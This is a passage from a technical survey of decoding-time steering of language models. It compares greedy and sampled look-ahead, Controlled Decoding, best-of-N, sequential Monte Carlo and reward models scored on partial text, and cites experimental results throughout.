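If the model is going to write greedily, the greedy continuation is exactly what it would write without further steering. When the score is the probability of the whole text, this guarantees that look-ahead produces text at least as probable as the plain greedy text. Li and Bertsekas (2024) prove this in *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains*, where they call the procedure rollout.

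Their reasoning also applies to a verifier if each look-ahead runs to the end of the text and the program picks the candidate with the highest score. After the candidate token, the look-ahead continues with the model's most probable token, which is always a candidate at the next step. The program therefore generates the best finished text from the previous step again, and replaces it only with one that scores at least as high. Since the best score never falls and the first look-aheads include the plain greedy text, the final text scores at least as high as the greedy one.

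The guarantee doesn't apply to a model that samples its tokens, because the greedy continuation is then only one of many texts it might write. In the example, suppose that "real" leads to a harmless ending such as "gentleman", with a score of 0.95, 55% of the time, and to an insult with a score of 0.05 the other 45%. Greedy look-ahead sees only the harmless ending and returns 0.95. The true expected score is

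0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.545.

If the scores for the other two words are accurate averages, the exact rule gives "complete", "friendly" and "real" probabilities of 0.06, 0.69 and 0.25, while greedy look-ahead gives "real" 0.37. If the program steers only this token and lets the model sample the rest, the finished text has an expected score of 0.43 without steering, 0.44 when the verifier scores the candidates before any continuation, 0.77 with greedy look-ahead, and 0.81 under the exact rule. Greedy look-ahead gets most of the possible improvement despite a large error on one of its three candidates.

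The program can also repair this kind of error. Once the text reads "a real", the next look-ahead starts separately from "gentleman" and from the insult, and weighting by the scores cuts the chance of the insult from 45% to 4%. "Real" still turns up too often. The opposite error is harder to undo. If 45% of the continuations of "complete" were harmless ("a complete gentleman"), its true score would be 0.455, nine times its greedy look-ahead score. The program would almost always reject the word, and the next step could not then correct the mistake.

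Sampled look-ahead draws continuations at random from the model's probabilities and averages their scores. The average is an unbiased estimate of E, but any single estimate can be far off. One sample after "real" scores either 0.95 or 0.05. The average of ten samples typically differs from 0.545 by about 0.14, and reducing that error to 0.05 takes about 80 samples.

Whether sampling is worth it depends on how typical the greedy continuation is. Suppose each continuation has one of two possible scores, and a share q of them have the same score as the greedy one. The error of greedy look-ahead is then proportional to 1 − q, while the typical error of an average of n samples is proportional to √(q(1 − q)/n). The two are equal when

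n = q / (1 − q).

For "real", q is 0.55 and n is 1.2, so two samples already do better than greedy look-ahead. For a token with q = 0.95, greedy look-ahead is as accurate as 19 samples. Its advantage is greatest when the candidate nearly determines the outcome. It doesn't measure the size of a risk, so it can't distinguish a 2% chance of an insult from a 40% chance if the most probable continuation is harmless in both cases.

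Taking several samples helps only if the program averages their scores. Lu and colleagues, and Wan and colleagues after them, use the best score when they sample more than one continuation. With ten samples after "real", at least one is almost certain to be harmless, so the best score is 0.95 and the greedy error comes back. The best score indicates whether a good ending is possible, which suits a strict rule that later steps can enforce. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026), which makes diffusion language models (models that fill in masked positions instead of writing from left to right) obey a formal grammar, accepts a proposed token if at least one of several likely completions satisfies the grammar. For a concept like harmlessness, the aim is to keep the model's own balance between acceptable texts, and the exact rule uses the average. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (Li, He and colleagues,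 2026) does average over sampled continuations, but it scores them by the model's own confidence, without a verifier.

In experiments, the type of look-ahead has made little difference. Lu and colleagues compared greedy look-ahead with sampling and with beam look-ahead, which extends several probable continuations side by side. On the fine-tuned GPT-2, human judges rated the three 2.59, 2.58 and 2.60 overall. A "soft" version, which feeds the model a blend of tokens at each position, was slightly better than greedy look-ahead when carefully tuned. Wan and colleagues found that a single sampled continuation did worst on both of their datasets, while greedy look-ahead did best on XSum and beam look-ahead did best on CNN/DM.

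These comparisons favor greedy look-ahead because the models wrote their final text greedily or by beam search, and a greedy continuation previews such text well. A chatbot that samples its replies is closer to the example with "real". An algorithm in *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) uses sampled look-ahead to generate images from tokens. It samples one continuation per candidate, turns each result into an image, and keeps the candidates whose images score best. With only one sample each, some candidates will be kept by luck, and the algorithm then discards the continuations that gave them their high scores.

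### Picking the highest score or weighting by probability

Nakshatri and colleagues use the model's probabilities only to form the candidate set. In the example, their procedure always picks "friendly" because 0.98 is more than 0.95, though a gap that small could easily be verifier error. If a fourth candidate had a probability of 0.002 and a score of 0.99, the procedure would pick it, however odd it sounded. Weighting by probability would choose it about 0.4% of the time.

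Weighting candidates by score and picking the highest-scoring one differ most at steps where the choice of token hardly affects the concept. If every candidate leads to harmless text and the scores lie between 0.96 and 0.98, weighting barely changes the model's probabilities. Picking the highest score means the verifier's score decides the token at every step, including the many unrelated to the concept. This is likely to make the text less fluent, because the model's probabilities are used only to select the top k candidates. It also makes the text less varied. For the one token in the example, always choosing "friendly" gives a KL divergence of 1.20 from the original model, while weighting gives 0.50.

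DeAL lies between the two. It takes the model's probability into account, but in most of their experiments Huang and colleagues chose the candidate with the highest total instead of sampling. In the example, this rule always chooses "complete" when λ is below 0.55 and "friendly" when it is above. Since h is at most 1 here, the verifier can add no more than λ to a candidate's total, so with a small λ, a sufficiently probable insult is chosen however badly it scores. The exact rule instead adds the logarithm of the score, which falls without limit as the score approaches zero.

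The right λ depends on how much the verifier's scores vary. Wan and colleagues chose large values, 25 for one dataset and 55 for the other, because their verifier gives similar scores to good and bad summaries. At 55, a score 0.01 higher makes up for a token being 1.7 times less probable.

There is decent evidence that look-ahead with weighting doesn't make the text worse. When Wan and colleagues combined it with beam search on XSum, human judges found no factual error in 56.5% of the summaries, up from 43.5% with beam search alone, and rated them the most informative of the five kinds compared. The summaries overlapped slightly less with the human-written references, but overlap is a poor measure here because more than 70% of those references contain claims that the article doesn't support. Part of the gain came from copying the article's wording more closely. Faithfulness rose by 30% in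 relative terms, while a measure of how much the summaries differed from the article's wording fell by 7%. Nakshatri and colleagues tested picking the highest score outright, but their main results cover only control and speed, not fluency.

### What k and d put out of reach

The program can only write tokens that are among the k most probable at their step. If all k candidates lead to an insult, look-ahead can only choose the mildest. A word missing from the candidates now may still appear later, but only if some candidate leads to a step where that word is among the top k.

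Huang and colleagues ran into this limit when they asked for summaries of at most ten words, with k = 5. When the prompt requested the length and there was no look-ahead, 16% of Falcon-7B-instruct's summaries were short enough. When look-ahead alone imposed the length, the share rose to 44%, but the share of faithful summaries fell from 79% to 48%. Without the length in the prompt, the model favoured long summaries, so its five most probable tokens rarely began a good short one. It summarised an article about a poet born in 1714 as "1714-died poet's work to be recreated in Strathnaver." With both the prompt and look-ahead, 73% of summaries were short enough and 72% were faithful. The prompt brought suitable tokens into the candidate set, which suggests treating prompting as a complement to look-ahead more than as an alternative.

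With a larger k, the program considers more candidates, but it has to score more continuations and admits less plausible tokens. Weighting the scores by the model's probabilities makes those tokens less likely to be chosen. If the program picks the highest score without this weighting, only the limit on k keeps the text fluent, so k has to stay small.

A small candidate set also works badly with a verifier that gives no partial credit. For the task of using every word on a list, Huang and colleagues set k = 10 and used a verifier that returned 1 if all the words were present and 0 otherwise. When none of the ten continuations contains every word, all ten candidates score 0 and the model chooses as it would without the verifier. This may be one reason the weakest of their three models, Dolly-v2-3B, used all the words in only 51% of cases, up from 30% without look-ahead. Nakshatri and colleagues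 instead gave credit for each word, so two words out of five scored 0.4.

The horizon d determines how early look-ahead can show where a text is heading. In "The new neighbour is a real help, unlike that idiot at number 12", the insult comes several words after "real", so a three-token horizon from that word doesn't reach it. When the goal is to avoid a concept, late detection is often good enough. At "unlike that", the insult is one token away, and the model can still continue differently. Requirements about the whole text need earlier detection. For the ten-word summaries, Huang and colleagues chose a horizon of 32 tokens, which covers about eleven words on their data. A much shorter look-ahead from the first word could not have shown whether a summary would exceed ten words.

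Looking further ahead doesn't always improve results, even setting aside the extra computation. When Lu and colleagues varied the horizon on the word-list task, results improved up to about 5 to 7 tokens and then got worse. They attributed the decline to the difficulty of approximating the distant future. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.8 at every step, a sampled text follows the greedy path for 7 tokens 21% of the time, and for 32 tokens less than 0.1% of the time. The later part of the continuation also leaves out the steering that the program will apply to those tokens, so a long greedy continuation can lower a candidate's score because of an insult that the program would have avoided.

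Wang, Kuo and Katz found another problem with long horizons when the score is the text's probability. On short image captions, translation quality rose from 31.7 to 32.4 BLEU as the horizon grew to four tokens. On longer news sentences, it rose from 27.5 to 27.7 with a horizon of two, then fell below 27.5 with a horizon of five. Their models overestimated the probability that a sentence was about to end, and longer look-ahead made the translations shorter. Every extra token lowers a text's probability, so this score favours candidates that lead to an early stop. A verifier's score has no built-in length penalty, so the finding is weaker evidence against long horizons when steering with a verifier.

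Short continuations sometimes work almost as well as full ones. Li and Bertsekas tested rollout on small artificial models for which they could compute the most probable 100-step sequence exactly. Greedy look-ahead closed roughly 60% of the gap between plain greedy choice and that optimum, and cutting each continuation to 10 steps hardly changed the result. But every step in their task contributes to the score, so the first ten already provide much of the information. A verifier's score may depend entirely on one word near the end. Some verifiers also work poorly on incomplete text, so Wan and colleagues let the model finish the whole summary each time.

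## Choosing a block of tokens at a time

Greedy look-ahead generates a continuation after every candidate token but keeps only one token. Keeping the whole continuation takes less computation. The program samples several blocks of, say, 16 tokens, scores the text with each block added, keeps the best block and repeats from its end. With 16 blocks per round, the model generates 16 tokens for each one it keeps, regardless of block length, compared with 320 in the earlier look-ahead example. However, the program has to accept or reject each block as a whole, so it can keep a weak ending because the block's opening is very good.

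The best-known version comes from *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024), first posted in 2023. The paper uses the same prefix scorer to adjust single tokens and to choose among blocks, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two methods.

### One prefix scorer, used in two ways

Controlled Decoding starts from a trade-off between reward and staying close to the original model. At each step it looks for the next-token probabilities that maximise

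λ × (expected gain in V) − (KL divergence from the original probabilities),

where V(x) is the average reward of the finished text if the unsteered model completes x, and λ sets how much the reward counts. V is the same kind of average as the expected attribute probability, but the reward can be any number. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this problem has one solution:

new p(v | x) ∝ p(v | x) · e^(λV(xv)).

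In terms of logits, the program adds λV to each candidate, as Reward-Augmented Decoding does with its own predictions.

This is close to the exact rule but not identical. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability, so V averages logarithms. In the earlier example, "a real" scored 0.95 in 55% of continuations and 0.05 in the rest, so the exact rule multiplies the probability of "real" by 0.545. With λ = 1, Controlled Decoding multiplies it by 0.25, which is e to the power of the average logarithm, and so penalises a risky token more heavily. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than one defined on whole texts.

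The scorer can be trained in two ways, CD-FUDGE and CD-Q. Like FUDGE, CD-FUDGE trains it on prefixes of the unsteered model's own responses, but to predict the final reward, by minimising the squared error. CD-Q borrows from Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Its training target is the actual reward when the text is finished, and otherwise the average of the scorer's own predictions one token later, weighted by the model's probabilities for that token.

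With the same predictions as before, CD-Q's target for "So long and thanks for" is the weighted average of the predictions for the four possible next words, 0.436. If the reward is 1 for texts with the property and 0 for the rest, CD-FUDGE uses the outcome of a single text, so its target is 1 or 0 and only averages 0.436 over many examples. CD-Q's targets are less noisy, and it can learn from texts that another source wrote. But its targets depend on the scorer's own predictions for later prefixes, so errors in those predictions spread to earlier prefixes.

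The program samples K possible next blocks of M tokens each from the unsteered model, keeps the block that gives the highest V, and repeats until it keeps one that ends the text. This rule has no λ. A larger K steers more strongly because the best of many samples usually scores higher than the best of a few.

### From one token to the whole answer

With M = 1, the program draws K single tokens and keeps the one with the highest V. For the same four words, K = 2 gives "all", "the", "your" and "that" probabilities of 0.19, 0.40, 0.28 and 0.13, which happens to be close to the exact rule's 0.20, 0.38, 0.31 and 0.11. K = 6 gives 0.01, 0.20, 0.62 and 0.17. This is a form of one-token adjustment, although it chooses among randomly drawn tokens and does not change the logits.

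When the block length M covers the whole answer, the method becomes best-of-N, which samples N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It then needs no prefix scorer, because an ordinary verifier can score complete answers.

How far best-of-N moves the model has a simple limit. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the KL divergence is at most

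ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Many earlier papers had treated this as the exact value, but it can be too high. If a model has only two equally likely answers, always giving the better one has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact for long answers, where the model almost never writes the same text twice. Beirami and colleagues also show that the chosen answer beats a fresh sample at most N/(N + 1) of the time. Without ties, this follows because each of N + 1 independent samples is equally likely to be the best. Best-of-4 therefore wins up to 80% of comparisons at a divergence of 0.64, and best-of-50 wins up to 98% at 2.93. These win rates use the same reward that picked the answer, and a different judge may well disagree with it.

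The limit on the divergence for blocks is the same expression with K in place of N, multiplied by the average number of blocks in the text. With K = 6, each block adds at most 0.96, so the limit for three blocks is about the same as for best-of-50. Three rounds of six allow 6³ = 216 possible combinations, but the program writes only 18 blocks and never produces most of those combinations.

### What Controlled Decoding achieved

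Mudgal and colleagues generated text with PaLM 2-XXS, the smallest model in a Google family from 2023, and trained the scorer starting from the same model. They tested three rewards: the length of a reply, its helpfulness and harmlessness, and the quality of a summary. For the last two, a much larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged how often the steered text was better than the unsteered text. They compared methods at equal KL divergence, and only at values below 10, because earlier work had found clear signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that.

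When the reward was reply length, choosing blocks with the CD-Q scorer matched best-of-N, the strongest baseline. With K = 6, it reached about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. Adjusting single tokens did worse, but still gave longer replies at a given divergence than DPO and IPO, which fine-tune the model on preferences. Length is a clean test because the measured result is the reward itself, but it is also an easy one because almost any block can be a step toward a longer reply.

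In the helpfulness and harmlessness experiment, which is more relevant to steering, adjusting single tokens improved replies little, while choosing blocks improved them substantially with either scorer. With K = 32, the blockwise CD-Q replies won about 70% of comparisons at a divergence of about 5. Best-of-N did better at the same divergence. On summaries, too, blockwise CD-Q beat IPO but did not match best-of-N.

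Both methods use the same scorer, so the gain over single tokens can't come from a better one. But choosing blocks changes three things at once. The program scores the text M tokens later, when there is more evidence about where it is heading. It also takes the candidate with the highest score instead of weighting candidates by their scores, and it picks from K samples instead of reweighting the whole vocabulary. Sampling among the K blocks in proportion to e^(λV) would help separate the effect of scoring later from the effect of how the block is selected.

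The paper's test of block length comes closest to doing this, since it varies M and always keeps the highest-scoring block. Longer blocks, up to the 32 tokens tested, generally gave a higher win rate at the same divergence, which suggests that scoring later does matter. However, the comparison uses the theoretical upper limit on divergence, not a measured value, and this limit is loosest for short blocks. For example, if the next token has a probability of 0.95 and the program draws six candidates, the limit is 0.96, but the true divergence is at most about 0.25 because most of the candidates are identical. The test therefore makes short blocks look worse than they are, and it is hard to say by how much.

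A more accurate scorer could explain much of Best-of-N's lead on helpfulness and harmlessness, so the lead is also hard to attribute to its longer horizon. Best-of-N ranked answers with the full reward model, which agreed with human preferences on 71% of test pairs. The two prefix scorers agreed on 63% when scoring the same finished replies, where guessing would give 50%.

The replies were also short. With K = 32, each block adds up to 2.5 to the divergence, so a total of about 5 means roughly two blocks per reply. With the same K, a 20-block answer could add up to 50, far outside the range that Mudgal and colleagues thought worth testing. Their results are therefore little evidence of how well this method steers long answers.

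The other experiments suggest that the method is flexible. Scorers trained for PaLM 2-XXS worked on two larger models in the family without retraining, and there blockwise CD-Q performed about as well as best-of-N. Rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness alone made replies longer, and adding a length penalty during decoding prevented this but lowered the win rate. Starting from a model already fine-tuned with DPO, K = 8 did at least as well as K = 32 on the original model at the same divergence, so fine-tuning can reduce the K needed.

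### Why blocks stay fluent and miss rare concepts

The original model generates every token of every block, conditioned on all the earlier text, and the program only chooses among the resulting blocks. This limits the damage a bad scorer can do. A block can be chosen only if it is among the K samples, and the chance of that is at most K times the block's original probability. If the model would write some garbled passage once in a million tries, then with K = 16 the program would choose it at most 16 times in a million, even if the scorer rates it above everything else. Adding λV to the logits has no comparable limit, because a large λ can make a very improbable token almost certain.

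The limits for each block multiply, so longer blocks are safer because a text contains fewer of them. In a text of 96 tokens with K = 16, choosing blocks of 32 tokens can raise the probability of a whole text by a factor of at most 16³, or 4,096. With blocks of one token, the factor is 16⁹⁶, which is too large to be a useful limit. Mudgal and colleagues report KL divergence and win rates instead of perplexity, so their evidence for fluency is indirect, but the argument doesn't depend on the model or the scorer.

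The same limit makes rare concepts difficult to reach. If 1% of blocks mention the wanted topic, 16 samples all miss it 85% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 300 samples. Adjusting one token at a time can do better here, because it can raise the probability of a word that starts at 0.001, as long as the word is in the candidate set. A good prefix scorer reduces the problem for blocks. In FUDGE's example, "mysterious ship" moved the text toward the topic of space before any listed word appeared. A block containing that phrase could be selected in one round and make the topic more likely in the next.

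Longer blocks work less well when the concept has to hold throughout the text. Suppose an answer has 20 sentences and each is polite half the time, independently of the others. About one complete answer in a million is polite throughout, so best-of-N on complete answers is impractical. If the program instead chooses one sentence at a time from 8 samples, each sentence is polite with a probability of 99.6%, and the whole answer with a probability of 92%, after writing only 160 sentences. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves more generally that, when rewards add up over the text, best-of-N needs exponentially more samples as the text grows, because the average reward of a long text is rarely far from its usual value. In the same setting, exact reweighting gives the same result symbol by symbol or block by block, so the disadvantage of long blocks comes from the limited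 number of samples.

### Keeping several drafts alive

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps several weighted drafts instead of committing to one block. The program extends each draft by a token or a block and multiplies its weight by the change in its score. From time to time it resamples, drawing a new set of drafts in proportion to the weights, so that strong drafts are copied and weak ones disappear, and then makes the weights equal again. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) describes the usual trigger for resampling, a low effective sample size. This size is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, so four drafts with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as only 1.9. With enough drafts, the method approaches the exact target, unlike always keeping the best block. Its main weakness is that resampling can fill the set with copies of one draft, and later steps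 can't recover the openings it discarded. A misleading early score makes this more likely, and *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that scorers of unfinished mathematical solutions are overconfident, the weaker one more so. Scores of unfinished text can also fail to reflect how it will turn out. In *Sampling for Quality* (2026), Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues let the program rewrite the last block of a copied, low-scoring draft and used sampled look-ahead to decide whether to accept the new version. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B solved 87.8% of the problems in the programming benchmark HumanEval, compared with 78.7% using ordinary sequential Monte Carlo and the same verifier. The comparison tested rewriting and look-ahead together, so the gain can't be attributed to look-ahead alone.

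### How long a block should be

The later paper *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) at first seems to contradict the finding that longer blocks are better. Son and colleagues steered the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 toward several rewards at once, using a prefix scorer for each reward and giving extra weight to whichever reward was doing worst. They compared blocks of 16, 64 and 256 tokens on conversations testing helpfulness and harmlessness. A reply won if the lower of its two rewards was higher than the lower reward of an unsteered reply. The win rate of every blockwise method fell as the blocks grew.

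Mudgal and colleagues compared block lengths at the same KL divergence, while Son and colleagues compared them at fixed K. With K fixed, shorter blocks give the program more choices, so they steer harder and move further from the original model. At K = 16 and blocks of 16 tokens, Son and colleagues give an upper limit of 27.7 on the divergence, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16. The two findings can both be true, because short blocks get more reward from a given number of samples, while longer ones may get more reward for a given divergence from the original model. GPT-4o preferred the heavily steered replies in 59% of comparisons, against 53% for a DPO-trained model with a divergence of only 0.5, so the additional steering produced a fairly small improvement.

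Blocks can also be too short. On UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, Son and colleagues tried block lengths from 4 to 128 tokens, and the worst reward improved most at 16 and 32. They suggest that very short blocks are hard for a scorer to distinguish. Four tokens often make little difference to how a reply turns out, so the highest score may mostly reflect the scorer's errors.

In mathematics, the best interval between checks depends on the model and the difficulty of the problem. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, measured this interval in reasoning steps, which the model separates with blank lines. Their program keeps several partial solutions, discards the low-scoring ones, and extends the rest by some steps before branching again. With the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checking every third step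 gave a peak accuracy about 4 points higher on the benchmark MATH-500 than checking every step. The weaker Llama-3.2-3B did best with a check at every step. Harder MATH-500 problems generally needed more frequent checks, but on the still harder AIME competition problems, less frequent checks often worked better when plenty of computation was available.

When Chen and colleagues chose the interval between checks using 250 separate problems, their program solved 90.1% of MATH-500 with a budget of 64 samples per problem. Checking every step gave 87.0% and best-of-N gave 87.6%, each with about twice the computation. This is good evidence against using one fixed interval for every model and task. It is weaker evidence about steering toward a concept, because one neutral sentence does less damage to a polite letter than a wrong step can do to a proof. Their program also branches for only one step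 at a time, so a longer interval adds text that is generated without comparing alternatives. In Controlled Decoding, a longer interval would mean comparing longer blocks.

The choice of block length also depends on the verifier. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues used blocks of 64 tokens for programming, where running tests and checking syntax can give useful feedback on small pieces of code. They used 512 for mathematics and science because their reward models gave informative scores only on longer stretches of reasoning.

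## The verifier and its errors on unfinished text

Greedy look-ahead and blockwise selection both score text before it ends. The prefix scorers in FUDGE and Controlled Decoding are trained on unfinished text, but most off-the-shelf classifiers and reward models are trained only on complete texts. Such a model still returns a number for "The new neighbour is a", but it was not trained to make that number estimate E, the average score of the texts that might follow.

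### Trained on complete texts, used on fragments

Reward models usually learn from pairs of complete replies in which people preferred one to the other. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss,

−log σ(r(preferred reply) − r(other reply)),

where r is the model's score and the logistic function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. No fragment appears in this formula. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a model can therefore minimise the loss whatever scores it gives to fragments. In their extreme example, every fragment scores 0 and only the finished reply gets a meaningful score. Adding such scores to the logits leaves every token except the last unsteered.

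The theorem describes what training allows, but real networks probably behave better. A polite letter and its first half share many words, so a network that scores the letter highly is likely to score the half fairly highly too. Rashid and colleagues also count Reward-Augmented Decoding among the methods with this fault, which seems wrong because its scorer learns from every prefix of the labelled texts. Their criticism applies to ARGS, which appends each candidate to the text so far, scores the result with an ordinary reward model, and adds that score to the candidate's log-probability. Experiments are needed to measure how much harm this does.

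### Does a fragment's score predict the final score?

In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) needed to score unfinished replies for a search that writes 128 openings, keeps the best 32, writes four continuations of each, and repeats until the replies are complete. Across many replies of up to 192 tokens to a single prompt, they found almost no correlation between an ordinary reward model's score for the first third of a reply and its score for the whole reply.

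They also tracked the score sentence by sentence. In one explanation of variance, it fell by 6.1 points when the text reached "you can use the following formula:", rose by 0.6 with the formula itself, and rose by another 4.1 when the text began to define the symbols. The low score at the colon would be reasonable if the reply ended there, but it is misleading when the reply is unfinished.

This finding challenges the assumption in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) that ordinary reward models remain accurate on fragments that end at a natural break in meaning. The paper's program finds these breaks from the language model's uncertainty. When the next-token probabilities are widely spread, a new segment is probably about to begin, so the program stops and scores the text so far. It keeps the segment it just generated if the score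 reaches a target that rises with length, and otherwise usually discards that segment and samples another.

Li and colleagues found that the scores of such fragments correlated strongly with those of the full replies on conversations from HH-RLHF. Qiu and colleagues used the same reward model and uncertainty threshold, and found that ending at a break improved the correlation only slightly.

The two results may measure different things. Li and colleagues seem to have compared replies to many prompts. Some prompts lead to higher scores than others for both partial and finished replies, which is enough to produce a correlation. Steering chooses between continuations of the same prompt, so the single-prompt test is more relevant, but one prompt is very little evidence. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) calculated the correlation separately for each of 100 prompts and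 found it generally positive.

The length of a fragment also affects how well its score predicts the final score. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), which used 50 HH-RLHF prompts, the correlation between the two scores rose from 0.51 after one block of tokens to 0.97 after three. Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. If there are no ties, the fragments' scores put 71% of pairs in the same order as the final scores after one block and 92% after three. Part of the rise is automatic, because a long fragment contains most of the final reply.

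Even a good verifier's scores for the opening of a reply can correlate weakly with final scores, because much of the reply is still undecided. If the opening determines a quarter of the variance in final scores, even a perfect verifier has a correlation of only √0.25, or 0.5. A better test is whether a different verifier can predict final scores more accurately from the same openings.

Qiu and colleagues ran such a test. When the ordinary reward model chose the openings, their search won only 51% to 53% of comparisons with best-of-N using the same amount of compute. They then switched to a score derived from a model fine-tuned with DPO. For each token, the score takes the log of the ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the original model's, and it gives earlier tokens more weight. With this score, the search won 62% for replies of up to 384 tokens. When they used the score only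 to pick among complete replies, they won 52%, so most of the gain came from judging openings. With a second DPO model, the figures were 63% and 57%, a less convincing gap. The openings therefore contained useful information that the ordinary reward model missed.

### Training on fragments

Rashid and colleagues propose a remedy called PARGS. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss to prefixes of every length, treating the first i tokens of the preferred reply as better than the first i tokens of the other. This assumption is often wrong for an individual pair, because a poor reply can begin well. But with enough data, the difference between two prefixes' scores gives the probability that a reply beginning with one will be preferred to a reply beginning with the other.

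On summaries of Reddit posts, PARGS had an average reward of 2.36 when it sampled its tokens, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, which chose them greedily. When both chose greedily, the averages were 2.06 and 1.57, with a standard error of about 0.2 each. On HH-RLHF dialogues, the two methods were indistinguishable, at −0.88 and −0.97 with standard errors of 0.19. Training reward models on fragments probably helps, but these results don't suggest that ordinary reward models are useless on fragments.

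The remedy also gives up the exact target distribution. In the exact rule, the value of E before a token equals its average after the token, taken over the possible next tokens, which is why the step probabilities multiply to the right distribution over whole texts. The new loss doesn't enforce this equality. Rashid and colleagues show that each prefix length effectively has its own target distribution, and that the rule for choosing a token is a ratio of two of these distributions.

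In a follow-up, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that both PARGS and Controlled Decoding can reject the opening of the best possible reply. Suppose one opening leads to rewards of 6 and −6 equally often, while another always leads to 4. Controlled Decoding averages the rewards, gets 0 and 4, and prefers the second opening. Rashid, Wu and colleagues propose scoring each opening by its best continuation, which gives 6 and 4 and so favors the first.

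As with taking the best of several sampled continuations, this works only if later steps can reliably find the good ending. Otherwise, the first opening produces a terrible reply half the time. If the target weights each finished text by e^r, where r is its reward, averaging e^r also resolves the example. The averages are then about 202 and 55, so the first opening wins without any search for its best ending. The error in this example therefore comes from averaging r rather than e^r.

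### What a continuation repairs

Look-ahead gives the verifier a longer fragment to score, which helps if the verifier errs because the fragment is too short. In reasoning tasks, *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) found that the score of a partial response had a correlation of about 0.78 with the final score after 32 tokens and more than 0.90 after 64. But those figures compare a fragment with the finished text that continued from it, whereas look-ahead discards the continuation it scores. A longer look-ahead therefore reduces the error from scoring a fragment but not the error from relying on one continuation.

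A toxicity classifier needs only enough text to include the insult, but 20 more tokens may not be enough to judge whether a reply is helpful. Wan and colleagues avoided this problem by generating every continuation to the end, so the verifier scored only finished text.

Stopping each continuation at a natural break is a partial repair that takes less work. With a fixed horizon, one candidate's continuation may end at a full stop and another's at a colon, and their scores may differ only for that reason. Li and colleagues found that ending segments at full stops gave replies that GPT-4 rated as highly as those from their uncertainty-based method, although it took about 55% more runs of the language model. Stopping at a full stop would not have corrected the low score for the explanation of variance, however, because the score recovered only after the formula and the start of its definitions.

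### When judging prefixes makes a task feasible

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how much a verifier with no such errors would help. In the paper's setting, a program must produce one text that satisfies a constraint and that a language model could have written. The program can have the model sample the next token after any text. A perfect prefix verifier determines whether a given unfinished text has a completion that satisfies the constraint.

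In the simplest case, a model writes D random zeros and ones, and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. Writing complete strings until one passes takes an average of 2^D × D calls to the model. With a prefix verifier, the program can reject each wrong digit at once, so it needs an average of two attempts per digit, or 2D calls. For D = 20, the prefix verifier reduces the average from about 21 million calls to 40.

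The computational hardness result uses the knapsack problem. Given D whole numbers, the program must choose some that add up to a required total, writing 1 for each number it includes and 0 for each it leaves out. Checking a finished string takes one sum, but finding a valid string is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A perfect prefix verifier can tell whether an unfinished string can still lead to the total, so the program can try both digits at each position and keep one that passes, using at most 2D checks. But computing this verifier is at least as hard as solving the knapsack problem, because a fast verifier would give a fast way to solve it.

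Botta and colleagues also construct a task that is hard because the model's behaviour is unknown. The string must contain an even number of ones, but the model always picks a last digit that makes the number odd, except after one secret string of D − 1 digits. Finding the secret takes on the order of 2^(D−1) calls, or about a billion for D = 31. Even their perfect prefix verifier would not help, because any unfinished string could still end with an even number of ones, and the verifier doesn't account for which endings the model can write.

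Even a perfect prefix verifier isn't enough to sample from the exact target, for the same reason that deleting a banned word at each step isn't. If a model writes three random binary digits, at least one of which must be 0, the seven valid strings should be equally likely. Rejecting digits one at a time instead produces "110" a quarter of the time and each of the other six an eighth of the time.

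### Erasing recent tokens

Real verifiers make mistakes, and they may detect a problem only after the token that caused it. Botta and colleagues therefore let the program backtrack. When a learned verifier flags the text, the program erases the last few tokens, replaces them with the same number of greedily chosen tokens, and then resumes sampling. A quota limits how often it can do this.

They first trained a small model to write balanced brackets and collected openings on which it tended to fail. Without erasing any tokens, the model completed 33% of them correctly. Erasing one token before continuing raised this to 37%, and erasing eight raised it to 79%. Evidently, the visible error often resulted from an earlier choice.

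In a more realistic experiment, CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, had to write tests for a Python function that appends an item to a list. The measure was the number of distinct correct tests as a share of the 800 requested. The verifier was a single linear layer that read the model's internal values. With up to four backtracks of four tokens each, the results were:

| Sampling method | Without backtracking | With backtracking |
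|---|---|---|
| Improbable tokens removed | 66.0% | 71.4% |
| All tokens allowed | 50.4% | 63.9% |
| All tokens allowed, extra randomness | 26.9% | 44.0% |

The gain of 5.4 points in the first row may be partly due to chance, since it is only slightly larger than the standard error of 4.2 points for sampling without backtracking. The gain of 17 points in the last row is hard to explain by chance. Backtracking helped most when sampling produced more mistakes to repair. Replacing the learned verifier with a program that always recognised an error raised the best result only to 71.9%, so the language model was probably the bottleneck. This task is unusually easy to verify, and a linear layer may do much worse at judging tone.

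### How small errors build up
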